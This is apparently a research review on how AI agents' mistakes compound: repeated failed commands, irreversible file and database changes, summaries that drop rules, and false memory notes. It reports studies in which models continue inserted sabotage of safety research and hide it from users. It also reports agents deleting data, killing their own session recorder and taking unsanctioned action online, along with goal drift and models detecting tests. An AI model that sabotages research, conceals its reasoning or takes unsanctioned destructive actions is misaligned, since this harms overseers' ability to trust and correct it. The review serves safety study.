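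Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeats of a command that has already failed, are the most common mistakes, but the first mistake in a run is more often a fault in reasoning or planning. Faulty actions make up 45% of all mistakes and 24% of first mistakes, while reasoning and planning faults make up 35% and 46%. In a typical sequence, an agent might make a false assumption about how a program works, then issue a string of commands that fail because of it.

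Root faults also account for a smaller share of mistakes as a run goes on, falling from 58% in the first third to 39% in the last. If the classification is right, most mistakes in the last third are consequences of earlier ones.

A second model agreed only moderately with the first (kappa 0.64) on which mistakes were roots and which were cascades. Both models were interpreting a transcript, so neither could check whether the later mistake would have happened without the earlier one.

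### Hard tasks as an alternative explanation

Errors could cluster this way even if no mistake ever caused another. Suppose 10% of runs involve a task so hard that the agent gets 45% of its steps wrong at random, while in the other 90% of runs it gets only 0.5% wrong. A wrong step then most likely comes from a hard run, so the next step has a high chance of being wrong too. Across all runs, the error rate is about 41% after a wrong step and 3% after a correct one, which nearly matches the real figures for software engineering.

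This mixture is too extreme. With 30 steps per run, about 77% of runs would have no mistakes, compared with 54% of real software engineering runs. The two-state chain, in which all runs are alike, gives 40%. A mixture with more levels of difficulty might fit better than either.

Differences between runs account for part of the clustering. Among runs with at least one marked mistake, the error rate after a correct step is roughly twice as high as in the full data. In these runs, a step is therefore about five or six times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one, compared with 11 to 14 times in the full data. Difficulty can still vary among these runs and within a single run, so the remaining clustering does not prove that one mistake causes the next.

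### Injecting errors into the history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether earlier errors cause later ones, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to reply with the total of the numbers so far.

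The researchers scored each update to the total separately, so an earlier error didn't automatically make later answers wrong. If a model had wrongly reached 40 when the true total was 50, and the next word was worth 7, it would still get credit for answering 47.

All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but the best model in the initial test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The models made almost no errors when they looked up a value or added two numbers as separate tasks, but they had difficulty doing both while keeping track of the total.

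Accuracy also fell as the conversation went on. This could be because the text was getting longer or because it contained more and more of the model's own errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a prefill, a history written by someone else and given to the model as if it were its own. They set the share of wrong answers in this history and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

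Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of injected errors in the history increased. The researchers set that share themselves, so this further drop was caused by the earlier errors and not by difficult tasks.

Length reduced accuracy less in larger models. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. This may be because language models learn to continue the pattern of the preceding text, which makes another wrong total more likely after many wrong ones.

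This is the clearest evidence for self-conditioning. But the experiment varied the share of errors over a long history, so it does not show how much damage one error does when the other 98 answers are correct.

### Why thinking models resisted

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out private reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

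Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, these models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards getting the task right and may weaken the tendency to continue the text as it stands. Second, the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn more independently. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

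Gemma 3 models prompted to write out their steps still made more errors when the history contained more errors. Asking the Gemma models to check their previous total helped at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better, but that is possible only because the next total depends on nothing older than the previous total.

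Thinking models may be less resistant to the effects of their earlier mistakes in long agent tasks than in the running-sum task. In the running-sum task, a model can ignore its earlier answers and add up the words' values again, because all the words are still in the text. A coding agent can't ignore an earlier edit in the same way, because the file now contains it. The agent may also need information from its past reasoning, such as why it ruled out a certain fix.

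### Evidence from agent tasks

Sinha and colleagues also looked for signs of self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions that require research and tools), 33% on a simulated shop, and 48% on household tasks described in text. One agent, for example, kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates show that the pattern is common, but unlike the injection experiment, they can't show what caused it.

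Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, ran a controlled test closer to real agent work. Each test item stops a run just before an action that will fail. Let $h$ be the history at that point, $a$ the failing action and $o$ the error message it produces. The measure is the change in the log-probability of writing the same action again:

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid h) - \log \pi(a \mid h, a, o)$$

$G$ is positive when seeing the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the action. It was negative on average for all six models in the study, both for simulated tool calls and for program repair with real error messages. When the choice was limited to four candidate actions, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always wrote the most likely next token, they repeated the failed call exactly on 19% of items, up from 0% before they saw it fail.

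To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had run. Most of the effect remained, and 83% of it came from having the call's wording in the history. In program repair, the error message pushed the models away from the faulty code, but not enough to overcome their tendency to copy it.

This copying effect could explain some streaks of wrong steps, since repeating a failed command is one of the most common faults in the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied. However, the six models tested for copying had at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most serious agents, and the effect was weaker in the larger ones. The test therefore shows that the mechanism exists, but not that it matters in current agents.

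Failed attempts might also harm later attempts at the same task. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a model in which an agent makes more errors per step if a failed attempt is still in its context. When fitted to results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, the model implies that a failed attempt in context makes the error rate 7.1 times higher. If attempts were independent, 98.6% of tasks should have succeeded within three tries, but only 81.2% did.

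Differences in task difficulty could produce the same shortfall. If each attempt were independent and had about a 76% chance of success, the agent would solve 98.6% of tasks within three tries. But an agent that always solved 76% of the tasks and never solved the others would still be at 76% after three tries. The fit therefore doesn't show whether the shortfall comes from a harmful history or from tasks the agent can't solve.

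A more direct test is to remove the history and see whether the agent does better. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) describes such a test with 20 attempts per condition. A fresh context changed how the agents failed but did not raise their success rate, which went from one success to none. With so few successes, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Gumaan found that deleting a failed call made exact repeats of it 2.6 times more frequent and did not change task success. The deletion returned the model to the context that had led to the bad call, and it made the call again.

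An earlier error may sometimes help an agent fix later ones. In the runs Duan and colleagues examined, agents that had resolved one error went on to resolve 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. The agents may have learned from the first repair, or some types of error may be easy to fix every time.

None of these studies repeats the injection experiment with a current thinking model on realistic work. Self-conditioning is well established on a simple task for models that answer without private reasoning, but the size of the effect in today's agents is unknown.

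### The position of the first error

A mistake can also lead the agent down a path from which the goal is hard to reach. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, using questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of facts. To find the birthplace of a film's director, for instance, the agent would move from the film to the director and then to a city. Every network contained at least one route to the right answer, so missing information could not explain a failure. Most questions needed one to four moves.

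The researchers compared four ways of choosing the next move, using the same language model in each comparison. The single-step method picks the move that looks best at that moment. Beam search keeps several partial routes but still ranks them by how good each move looked. Lookahead tries out two moves before choosing. Their own method, FLARE, simulates many longer routes, uses the results to re-rate the first move, and plans again after every move.

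| Method | Average position of first error | Recovery after first error |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | Move 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | Move 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | Move 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | Move 3.2 | 29.7% |

Agents rarely reached the right answer after an early error when they used the single-step method or beam search. With lookahead, agents using the same underlying model recovered more often, wherever the first error occurred.

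The agents often went wrong at the first move. The researchers identified traps, moves that look attractive but lead to a region where the answer is out of reach or much further away. The single-step method chose a trap as its first move in 55.6% of cases, while FLARE did so in 17.8%.

The researchers then chose the first move for every agent. The methods performed about equally well when that move was correct, and all of them failed when it was a trap. This is causal evidence that one early choice can decide a run, because the researchers set the first move themselves and kept the question the same.

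Many traps were designed to cut off the answer, which partly guarantees the result for traps. Forcing a correct start is more informative, because it removed most of the difference between the methods without changing how they chose later moves. But these tasks are very short. The first move is a third of a three-move route, whereas a coding agent may have dozens of steps in which to discover and undo a bad start.

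The runs from Rahman and colleagues provide only weak evidence about longer tasks. In the failed runs they selected for a benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 7 in computer use and step 14 in software engineering, although median run lengths were almost the same. Agents also recovered less often in computer use. This is consistent with early mistakes doing more damage, but the two domains differ in too many other ways to test that idea.

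Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated household, where some actions make the goal permanently unreachable. Agents that planned further ahead made their first irreversible error later and completed more tasks. Better planning may have improved both results separately, so this comparison can't show that delaying the error helped agents complete more tasks.

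## How a mistake persists in files, databases and summaries

If a model's own errors make further errors likelier while they remain in its context, an obvious remedy is to clear the context and let it start again. In the notation used earlier, such a reset does this:

$$(h_t, e_t) \rightarrow (h_0, e_t)$$

Clearing the context returns the history to the original request but doesn't undo the agent's changes to the environment. Suppose the harness does this at step 20 of the run with the deleted configuration file. The context again contains only a request to fix a failing test. The file is still missing and commands still fail, but the history no longer includes the delete command, which named the file. The reset may stop the model from repeating its failed repairs, but it also makes the cause of the failures harder to find.

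Restoring the files from a snapshot as well would bring the configuration file back. But a snapshot covers only what someone thought to include in it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this limit while testing agents that had internet access. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, reports that agents took unsanctioned action online in 10 of 122 runs. One agent left material on a public website, and agents in later runs found and used it. The agent left it there deliberately rather than by mistake, but resetting the test machines would not have removed it. AISI had to work with the website's owner to clean up.

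### Steps that read and steps that change something

A read-only step, such as printing a file or querying a database, adds text to the agent's history but leaves the environment unchanged. A state-changing step, such as editing a file or issuing a refund, alters something that later steps or other people may rely on. If an agent misreads a file, clearing its context removes the misunderstanding, unless the agent has already acted on it.

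Whether an agent can reverse a change depends on the circumstances as much as on the command. A configuration file, for example, is easy to restore only if a copy exists. An agent can correct a wrong entry in a customer database, but it can't unsend an email that quoted the entry. The agent also has to know that it made a mistake, and many wrong actions produce no error message.

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) checked how many real agent errors can be repaired. They collected 129 errors that agents had made during ordinary attempts at tasks in simulated phone-company, banking and personal apps, and saved the history and environment just after each one. They repaired 57 of the errors and proved from the environment's code that no available operation could repair the damage from another 15. It is unknown whether the remaining 57 can be repaired.

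The researchers also traced 30 simulated runs step by step to see when repair became impossible. In nine runs they could identify the exact moment, and each time it was the wrong action itself. In 14 others, the error was still repairable at the end. Repair may be harder in real environments, because backups expire and other people build on the wrong data.

### State-changing steps in failed runs

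*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether state-changing steps account for more failures than read-only ones. It covers runs on software tasks and on τ-Bench, where an agent serves a simulated airline or online-shop customer and must follow the company's written policy. Only 14–18% of the steps in the τ-Bench runs change state.

One definition of a decisive deviation compares a failed run with a successful one on the same task. If the two runs match through step $t-1$ and differ at step $t$, the failed run's action at step $t$ is the decisive deviation. This definition can pick out the wrong step, because two runs often diverge for harmless reasons. For example, if the failing agent looks up a flight at step 3 that the successful agent didn't, and then cancels the wrong booking at step 12, the lookup counts as decisive.

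The statistical analysis covers only τ-Bench and counts actions instead. Let $d_m$ be the difference between the number of state-changing actions in a run and in the reference solution, and let $d_r$ be the same difference for read-only actions. A logistic regression estimates how each affects the chance of success:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})} = \beta_0 + \beta_m d_m + \beta_r d_r$$

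Each additional state-changing deviation multiplies the odds of success by $e^{\beta_m}$. The estimated reductions in the odds are as follows:

| Model | Shop, state-changing | Shop, read-only | Airline, state-changing | Airline, read-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 1% | 87% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 55% | 2% | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 9% | 96% | 19% |

(The paper's abstract swaps the 92% and the 96%.) An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 96% lowers its success rate to about 14%, while cutting them by 19% lowers it to about 76%.

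These figures probably overstate the danger of a state-changing mistake. τ-Bench grades a run largely by comparing the final database with the correct one, so an agent that makes one change too many or too few will usually fail by definition. An extra lookup can't fail a run this way. The measure also treats missing and extra changes alike, so an agent that gives up before issuing a required refund gets the same score as one that issues an extra refund, although only the second has changed anything. If an agent cancels the wrong booking, the measure misses the mistake because the number of changes is still right.

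Cuadron and colleagues built a safeguard that focuses on state-changing steps. Before each one, a second model describes the proposed action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. The second model also gives the agent a short reminder of the relevant rules and filters the history so that old confirmations don't crowd out useful information.

On airline tasks that the researchers had corrected by hand, the safeguard raised success from 58.5% to 78.2% for Qwen3-Thinking, from 72.1% to 80.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 78.9% to 82.0% for GPT-5. On the corrected shop tasks, Qwen3-Thinking gained about 11 points, GPT-5 gained less than 2, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 1. In a separate comparison on the airline tasks, reminders and confirmations each added about 10 points for Qwen3-Thinking, and about 20 together. On software tasks, where there was no user to ask, reminders alone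 raised Qwen3-Thinking's success from 42.6% to 45.1%.

The simulated customer always answers and has a clear goal, which may make confirmation look more useful than it would be with a busy person. The researchers also didn't test the same number of confirmations at read-only steps, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from asking for confirmation specifically at steps that change state.

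### Destructive steps in runs that succeed

A mistake that changes files or data can do lasting damage without affecting the task. Rahman and colleagues searched all their runs, including those that solved the task, for unsafe actions, and their main judge model flagged 65. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. The most common were overwriting files (19 cases), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). In 97% of cases, the agent didn't acknowledge any risk.

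Many of these actions came late in long runs, when agents cleared files or freed resources to keep working. One agent deleted the installed packages its environment depended on. Another killed the process that was recording its own session, and still got credit for solving the task.

Annotators marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps, probably because they counted a step as an error only if it led away from a solution. Deleting someone else's data to free disk space may bring the agent closer to a solution. A plain keyword search would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

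Such cases seem to be rare. Between 3 and 14 solved runs, or roughly 0.3% to 1.2%, contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two judge models did the counting. No human count establishes which end of that range is closer to the truth.

### Starting from another agent's failed run

Researchers can measure how much inherited mistakes hurt performance by handing one agent's workspace to another. Letta, a company that builds long-lived agents, did this with a set of Linux terminal tasks. It had a weak model, gpt-4o-mini, attempt the tasks, kept only the failed runs, and started stronger models from what those runs had left behind. According to Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), five models solved 11.2% of these tasks on average, compared with 26.3% on the original benchmark.

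Part of that drop must come from the choice of tasks, because the test leaves out the runs in which gpt-4o-mini succeeded, and those are likely to involve easier tasks. Suppose gpt-4o-mini solved a share $g$ of the tasks and the stronger models would always solve those too. Their average from a clean start on the remaining tasks would then be

$$\frac{0.263 - g}{1 - g}$$

With $g$ at 10%, the average falls to 18.1% even without inherited mistakes. With $g$ at 17%, it falls to 11.2%, which would account for the entire drop. The effect of inherited mistakes is therefore between 0 and 15 points, and measuring it would require scores from clean starts on the same tasks.

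Letta's comparison of three starting conditions avoids this problem because it uses the same failed runs in each. Models did best when they received only the altered environment, worse when they also received a summary of the earlier actions, and worst when they received the full list of actions. This fits the evidence on self-conditioning, although here another model made the errors in the history.

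The ranking of the models also changed. Claude Sonnet 4 led from a clean start with 34.8% but came third in recovery, while GPT-5, which scored 20.2% on the original tasks, came first. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate skill, but Claude Sonnet 4 may have earned more of its original score on the easy tasks that the test removed. The absolute scores are out of date. By May 2026, several agents scored above 70% from a clean start on a later version of the benchmark, according to the Terminal-Bench leaderboard.

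Unlike Letta's test, *ContinuityBench* has a control, because it runs the same tasks with and without an interruption. After the interruption, an agent resumes from the live environment. Average success for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 41.7% without the interruption to 28.0% with it. The interrupted runs need not contain any mistake, so the drop comes from the agent losing its place in a half-finished job. This may also explain part of the difficulty in Letta's test.

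A summary alone worked better than a summary with the full action history in 11 of 18 settings. Eighteen fair coin tosses would give 11 or more heads about a quarter of the time, so this result only weakly supports Letta's finding that the full history hurts performance.

An agent that takes over also has to decide how much of the earlier work to trust. *Do Not Restart* (2026) proposes a method for finishing inherited work without undoing or repeating what the previous agent achieved, such as paying an invoice. An agent that follows this method keeps earlier commitments that the record supports without reconsidering whether they were wise, so it could preserve a mistake along with the progress.

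Dokme and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on repairing a specific mistake. They had 12 models continue from 129 saved errors, with four levels of help. To recover fully, an agent had to correct the error, protect other data and complete the task. In the phone-company and banking tasks, it also had to tell the customer about the error.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol corrects the error | GPT-6.1-sol fully recovers | All models correct the error | All models fully recover |
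|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Told that an earlier action was wrong | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Told which action was wrong | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Given a repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best of the 12 models. Ten of the others were open-weight models, many of them small, so the overall averages are weak evidence about frontier agents. The rates also include errors that nobody can repair. Among the 57 errors with a known fix, the best model fully recovered from 54% on the two sets of tasks it attempted, and only with a repair plan.

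Knowing that something went wrong, or even where, barely helped most models. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that agents that noticed their mistakes recovered no more often than those that didn't.

Agents also sometimes finished the task without repairing the damage. On the personal-app tasks, 40 of the 84 successful continuations left the original error in place. In some, the agent never refunded a duplicate payment.

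### What summaries add and leave out

On long tasks the history eventually outgrows the context window, and the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. The agent's only information about its earlier work is then the summary and whatever it can look up again. If the summary contains a mistake, the agent has no original record to compare it with.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 667 summaries from a widely used agent system working on simulated personal apps. They checked whether each entry had a source in something the environment had returned or in the previous summary. They found no such source for 3.4% of recorded identifiers and 67.7% of to-do items. An entry without a source can still be true, since a correct plan or an accurate restatement of the user's request also counts as unsupported. But the agent can't distinguish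 unsupported entries from established facts.

In one task, a user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became an instruction to send the friend the film list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on an entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support, 3 contradicted something the environment had returned, and only 4 were supported.

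Only about a fifth of the unsupported plans and decisions reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. But the summarising model kept adding more, so each new summary contained about four of them, and deleting them once would not be enough.

Min and Chen then deleted the unsupported entries and left the agent and the summariser unchanged. The share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points across two benchmarks and two models. This suggests the entries caused some of the failures, although the shorter summaries may have helped too.

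Frontier models can cope with a lot of compaction when their work is on disk. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied how much text could build up before the harness wrote a summary. At the lowest limit, the OpenAI models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. At the highest, the three models that compacted regularly went through two or fewer.

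Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on a test of reproducing research papers. The experiments covered only a few tasks, with two runs per setting, so they could have missed small effects.

Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the files. These keep good edits as well as bad ones, so an agent that forgets what it has built can read the code to find out.

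Rules have no such backup. On one benchmark, the opening prompt banned three kinds of cheating, and the summaries were supposed to keep these rules. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three, and the tenth omitted about two. Each summary builds on the last, so an omitted rule rarely comes back.

In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the users' requirements for what to build but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. If a user had told the agent in our example not to touch the settings folder and a summary left that instruction out, the agent would have found no record of it in the workspace. It is less clear how often a lost rule leads to a violation. In the benchmark runs, agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction.

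### False beliefs in memory files

Many agents also keep notes for future sessions. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a note is wrong. They put coding agents on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring, gave them no task, and let them explore for 30 hours. Every hour the software cleared the agents' context and reset the island, so only the agents' files carried over.

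One agent had falsely written that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them into position instead. The researchers copied the agent, erased every mention of this belief from the copy's files, and asked both versions to build the tallest tower they could in an hour. Over five runs each, the edited copy built significantly taller towers. Since the context and the island had both been reset, the difference had to come from the files. This is clean causal evidence, but it comes from a single agent, which the researchers picked because it built poor towers.

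The notes helped overall. Experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for agents without notes. Agents also corrected some false beliefs. One had recorded that placing the rock was impossible, then later tried again from a different height and succeeded. But a note that something is impossible gives an agent a reason not to try it, so this kind of error may last longer than most.

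An agent can record a guess as if it were a fact. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines the long-term memories of two personal assistants, in which 86% to 100% of the stored proposals that the user had never accepted appeared as confirmed information.

Removing a false note may not remove its effects, because the agent may already have used it to write others. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes this as error reproduction, in which a mistaken note shapes what the agent does and the agent then writes new notes based on the result. For example, an agent that wrongly noted that a project ignores its settings folder might later note that the files there are safe to delete. Someone who corrected the first note would still have to find and correct the second.

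## Whether models continue a misaligned action or correct it

Most of the mistakes described so far were failures of skill, such as a wrong assumption or an invalid command. But editing the test at step 39 of the invented example was a misaligned action, meaning one that breaches the agent's goal or rules. An agent can do this very competently. A model with such an action in its history may continue in the same direction, even if it would never have taken the first such action itself.

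To test this, researchers take a run that has already gone wrong, cut it off at some step, and give the record to a model as a prefill. The model then takes the next steps. Sinha and colleagues used this technique for errors of skill. If the cut comes just after step 39, the model could continue the breach by reporting that the code works, correct it by restoring the test and telling the user what happened, or ignore it and tidy up unrelated code, which would leave the altered test in place.

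### Sabotage of safety research

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) applies this method to a particularly worrying kind of breach, the sabotage of safety research. AI companies increasingly use their own models for this research, and a model that secretly did it badly could make later models less safe. AISI tested four Anthropic models: pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, plus Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

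Each model acted as a research agent inside an AI company and worked without human help on tasks from 297 scenarios. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier version of the test built its scenarios. Each one combines a purpose, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, with a task, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor. In some scenarios, the research will change the same model that is doing the work. A second language model plays the user and makes up the results of the agent's commands.

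AISI first let the models start these tasks with a clean history and found no sabotage. An automatic grader flagged a few runs, but human reviewers judged these to be grader errors. Souly and colleagues had also found no sabotage in four older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.

For the continuation test, a separate model wrote realistic runs in which an agent had begun to sabotage the research. AISI cut these runs off at various points and had each model continue them. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. The result for Opus 4.7 does not show that it repaired the damage or told anyone about the sabotage.

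AISI also compared the models' private reasoning with what they presented to the user, in cases where the history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it. Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI is uncertain what causes the difference.

### Results for later models

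AISI repeated the tests for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. The two share the same underlying model, which AISI tested without Fable's extra safeguards.

| Model | Continued sabotage, April | Continued sabotage, June | Mismatch between reasoning and output, April | Mismatch between reasoning and output, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
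| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | – | 5–8% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | – | 5–8% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 1% | – | 15% |
| Opus 4.8 | – | 1% | – | 0% |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 2% | 65% | 68% |
| Mythos 5 | – | 14% | – | 69% |

The rate for Mythos Preview fell from 7% to 2% between the two rounds. AISI had switched from a pre-release version to the released one and made the simulated environments more realistic, so either change could explain the drop. A difference of a few percentage points between rounds is therefore weak evidence about the models.

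The gap within the June round is more convincing, because every model faced the same test. Mythos 5 continued sabotage seven times as often as Mythos Preview, and AISI calls the increase noteworthy. If the mismatch is as common in histories without written reasoning as in those with it, Mythos 5 continued sabotage and hid it in roughly 10% of all cases. The mismatch figures for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are much less reliable, because these models rarely continued sabotage.

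From a clean start, Mythos 5 looked no worse than the other three models. It sabotaged no research and partially refused only 7.2% of the safety tasks, compared with 14.6% to 18.1% for the others. A developer that tested only clean starts would have missed the difference.

Newer models are not consistently better at resisting the influence of bad behavior earlier in a conversation. In a separate audit, Anthropic had another model insert harmful turns into a conversation as if the tested model had written them. Mythos 5 did about as badly as the older Sonnet 4.6 and worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, although Sonnet 5 had improved on most other measures of alignment.

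AISI's testing has a gap after that. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that AISI had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model lists no alignment tests by AISI.

### Goal drift

An agent can also abandon its goal gradually, which researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied it with a simulated task in which the agent manages a stock portfolio for a fictional firm. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and each available stock suits only one of these goals. News articles and emails from unhappy investors push the agent towards the other goal, but never directly instruct it to switch.

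In a harder version, the agent has to pursue the opposite goal temporarily, as a means to its real one, and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed its real goal almost perfectly even after a temporary phase of more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps.

Arike and colleagues tested whether agents fail to switch back because the original instructions are too far away in the text. They replaced the temporary phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance alone explains little of the drift.

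Another possible cause is pattern-matching, in which the agent continues the behavior in its history. To test this, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. An agent that copied this pattern would write gibberish, fail to trade, and receive the highest possible drift score. Drift rose with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original task tended to be the most affected, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. Copying gibberish is also quite different from adopting another goal.

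The researchers also swapped histories between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown no drift in how it invested new money in 240 runs that continued its own history, but it showed some when it continued GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude's history. Most of these differences were not statistically significant either, and Claude still did far better than GPT-4o mini when both continued the same history.

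### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested such handovers with newer models. They measure drift at each step by what the agent holds at that point:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

Here $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that suit the agent's assigned goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that suit the competing goal, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. An agent with everything in the right stocks scores 0, and one with everything in the wrong stocks scores 1. With 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones, the score is 0.2. An agent that drifts can get back to 0 by moving all its money into the right stocks.

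When started fresh, all the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had them continue for 10 steps from a 30-step history in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before they act usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Every model received the same GPT-4o mini run, so the results may depend partly on that run.

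The study includes several other handovers, two of them in a simulated emergency room:

| Handover from GPT-4o mini | Models that consistently returned to the goal |
|---|---|
| Stock trading, 30 steps under pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| Stock trading, goal switch after 16 steps | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking |
| Stock trading, goal switch after 32 steps | GPT-5.1 |
| Emergency room, under pressure | All except Qwen3-235B |
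| Emergency room, goal switch | All except Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking |

After the 32-step goal switch, most models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. The score measures holdings, so a model can score badly even if it never buys the wrong stocks. Suppose it inherits $100 million of the wrong stocks and invests $10 million a quarter in the right ones. If prices stay the same, its drift score is still 0.5 after ten quarters. Inherited drift scores therefore reflect both how the history influences a model's new decisions and whether the model corrects the portfolio it inherited.

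Menon and colleagues count this failure as drift because the system prompt explicitly told the agents to use their whole budget, including the stocks they already held. GPT-5-mini consistently returned fully to its goal when the prompt included this instruction, but struggled to do so without it. An apparent change of goal may therefore sometimes be a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction.

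In the emergency room, the agent sorts a queue of patients. It is instructed to put insured patients first but faces pressure to put the sickest first. Most models recovered well. The researchers suggest this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, or because of the models' own values or the length of the simulations. Recovery may also be easier because an agent can reorder an inherited queue in one action, while correcting an inherited portfolio takes many sales.

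A model may also keep pursuing an old goal because of its own history. In another experiment, models pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. None of the earlier actions were misaligned when the models took them, so an agent can persist in a course of action without having a tendency towards bad behaviour in itself.

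How well a model followed its system prompt in ordinary use poorly predicted whether it would drift. When a user's message contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, but it was also among the models most likely to inherit drift.

### Whether an inserted history is a fair test

A model might react differently to a prefill if it can tell that someone else wrote it. In the full paper on AISI's April tests, Kirk, Souly and colleagues call this ability prefill awareness and report that it was low in all four models, so the models probably treated the sabotage as their own earlier work. If later models become better at recognising prefills, their continuation rates will be harder to interpret, because a model might reject a history that it recognises as someone else's yet continue a similar one of its own.

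Models may also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. In April, the pre-release version of Opus 4.7 mentioned unusually often that it might be in a test, which casts some doubt on its 0% rate. The June round is a partial check, because its environments were more realistic and models hardly ever mentioned being tested. Opus 4.7 still continued sabotage in only 1% of cases. If suspicion had been hiding a strong tendency to continue, the rate should have risen more.

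But a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. When AISI showed Mythos 5 a real record of agent work alongside a synthetic one and asked which was which, the model was right 84% of the time. Opus 4.7 was right 60% of the time, not far above chance.

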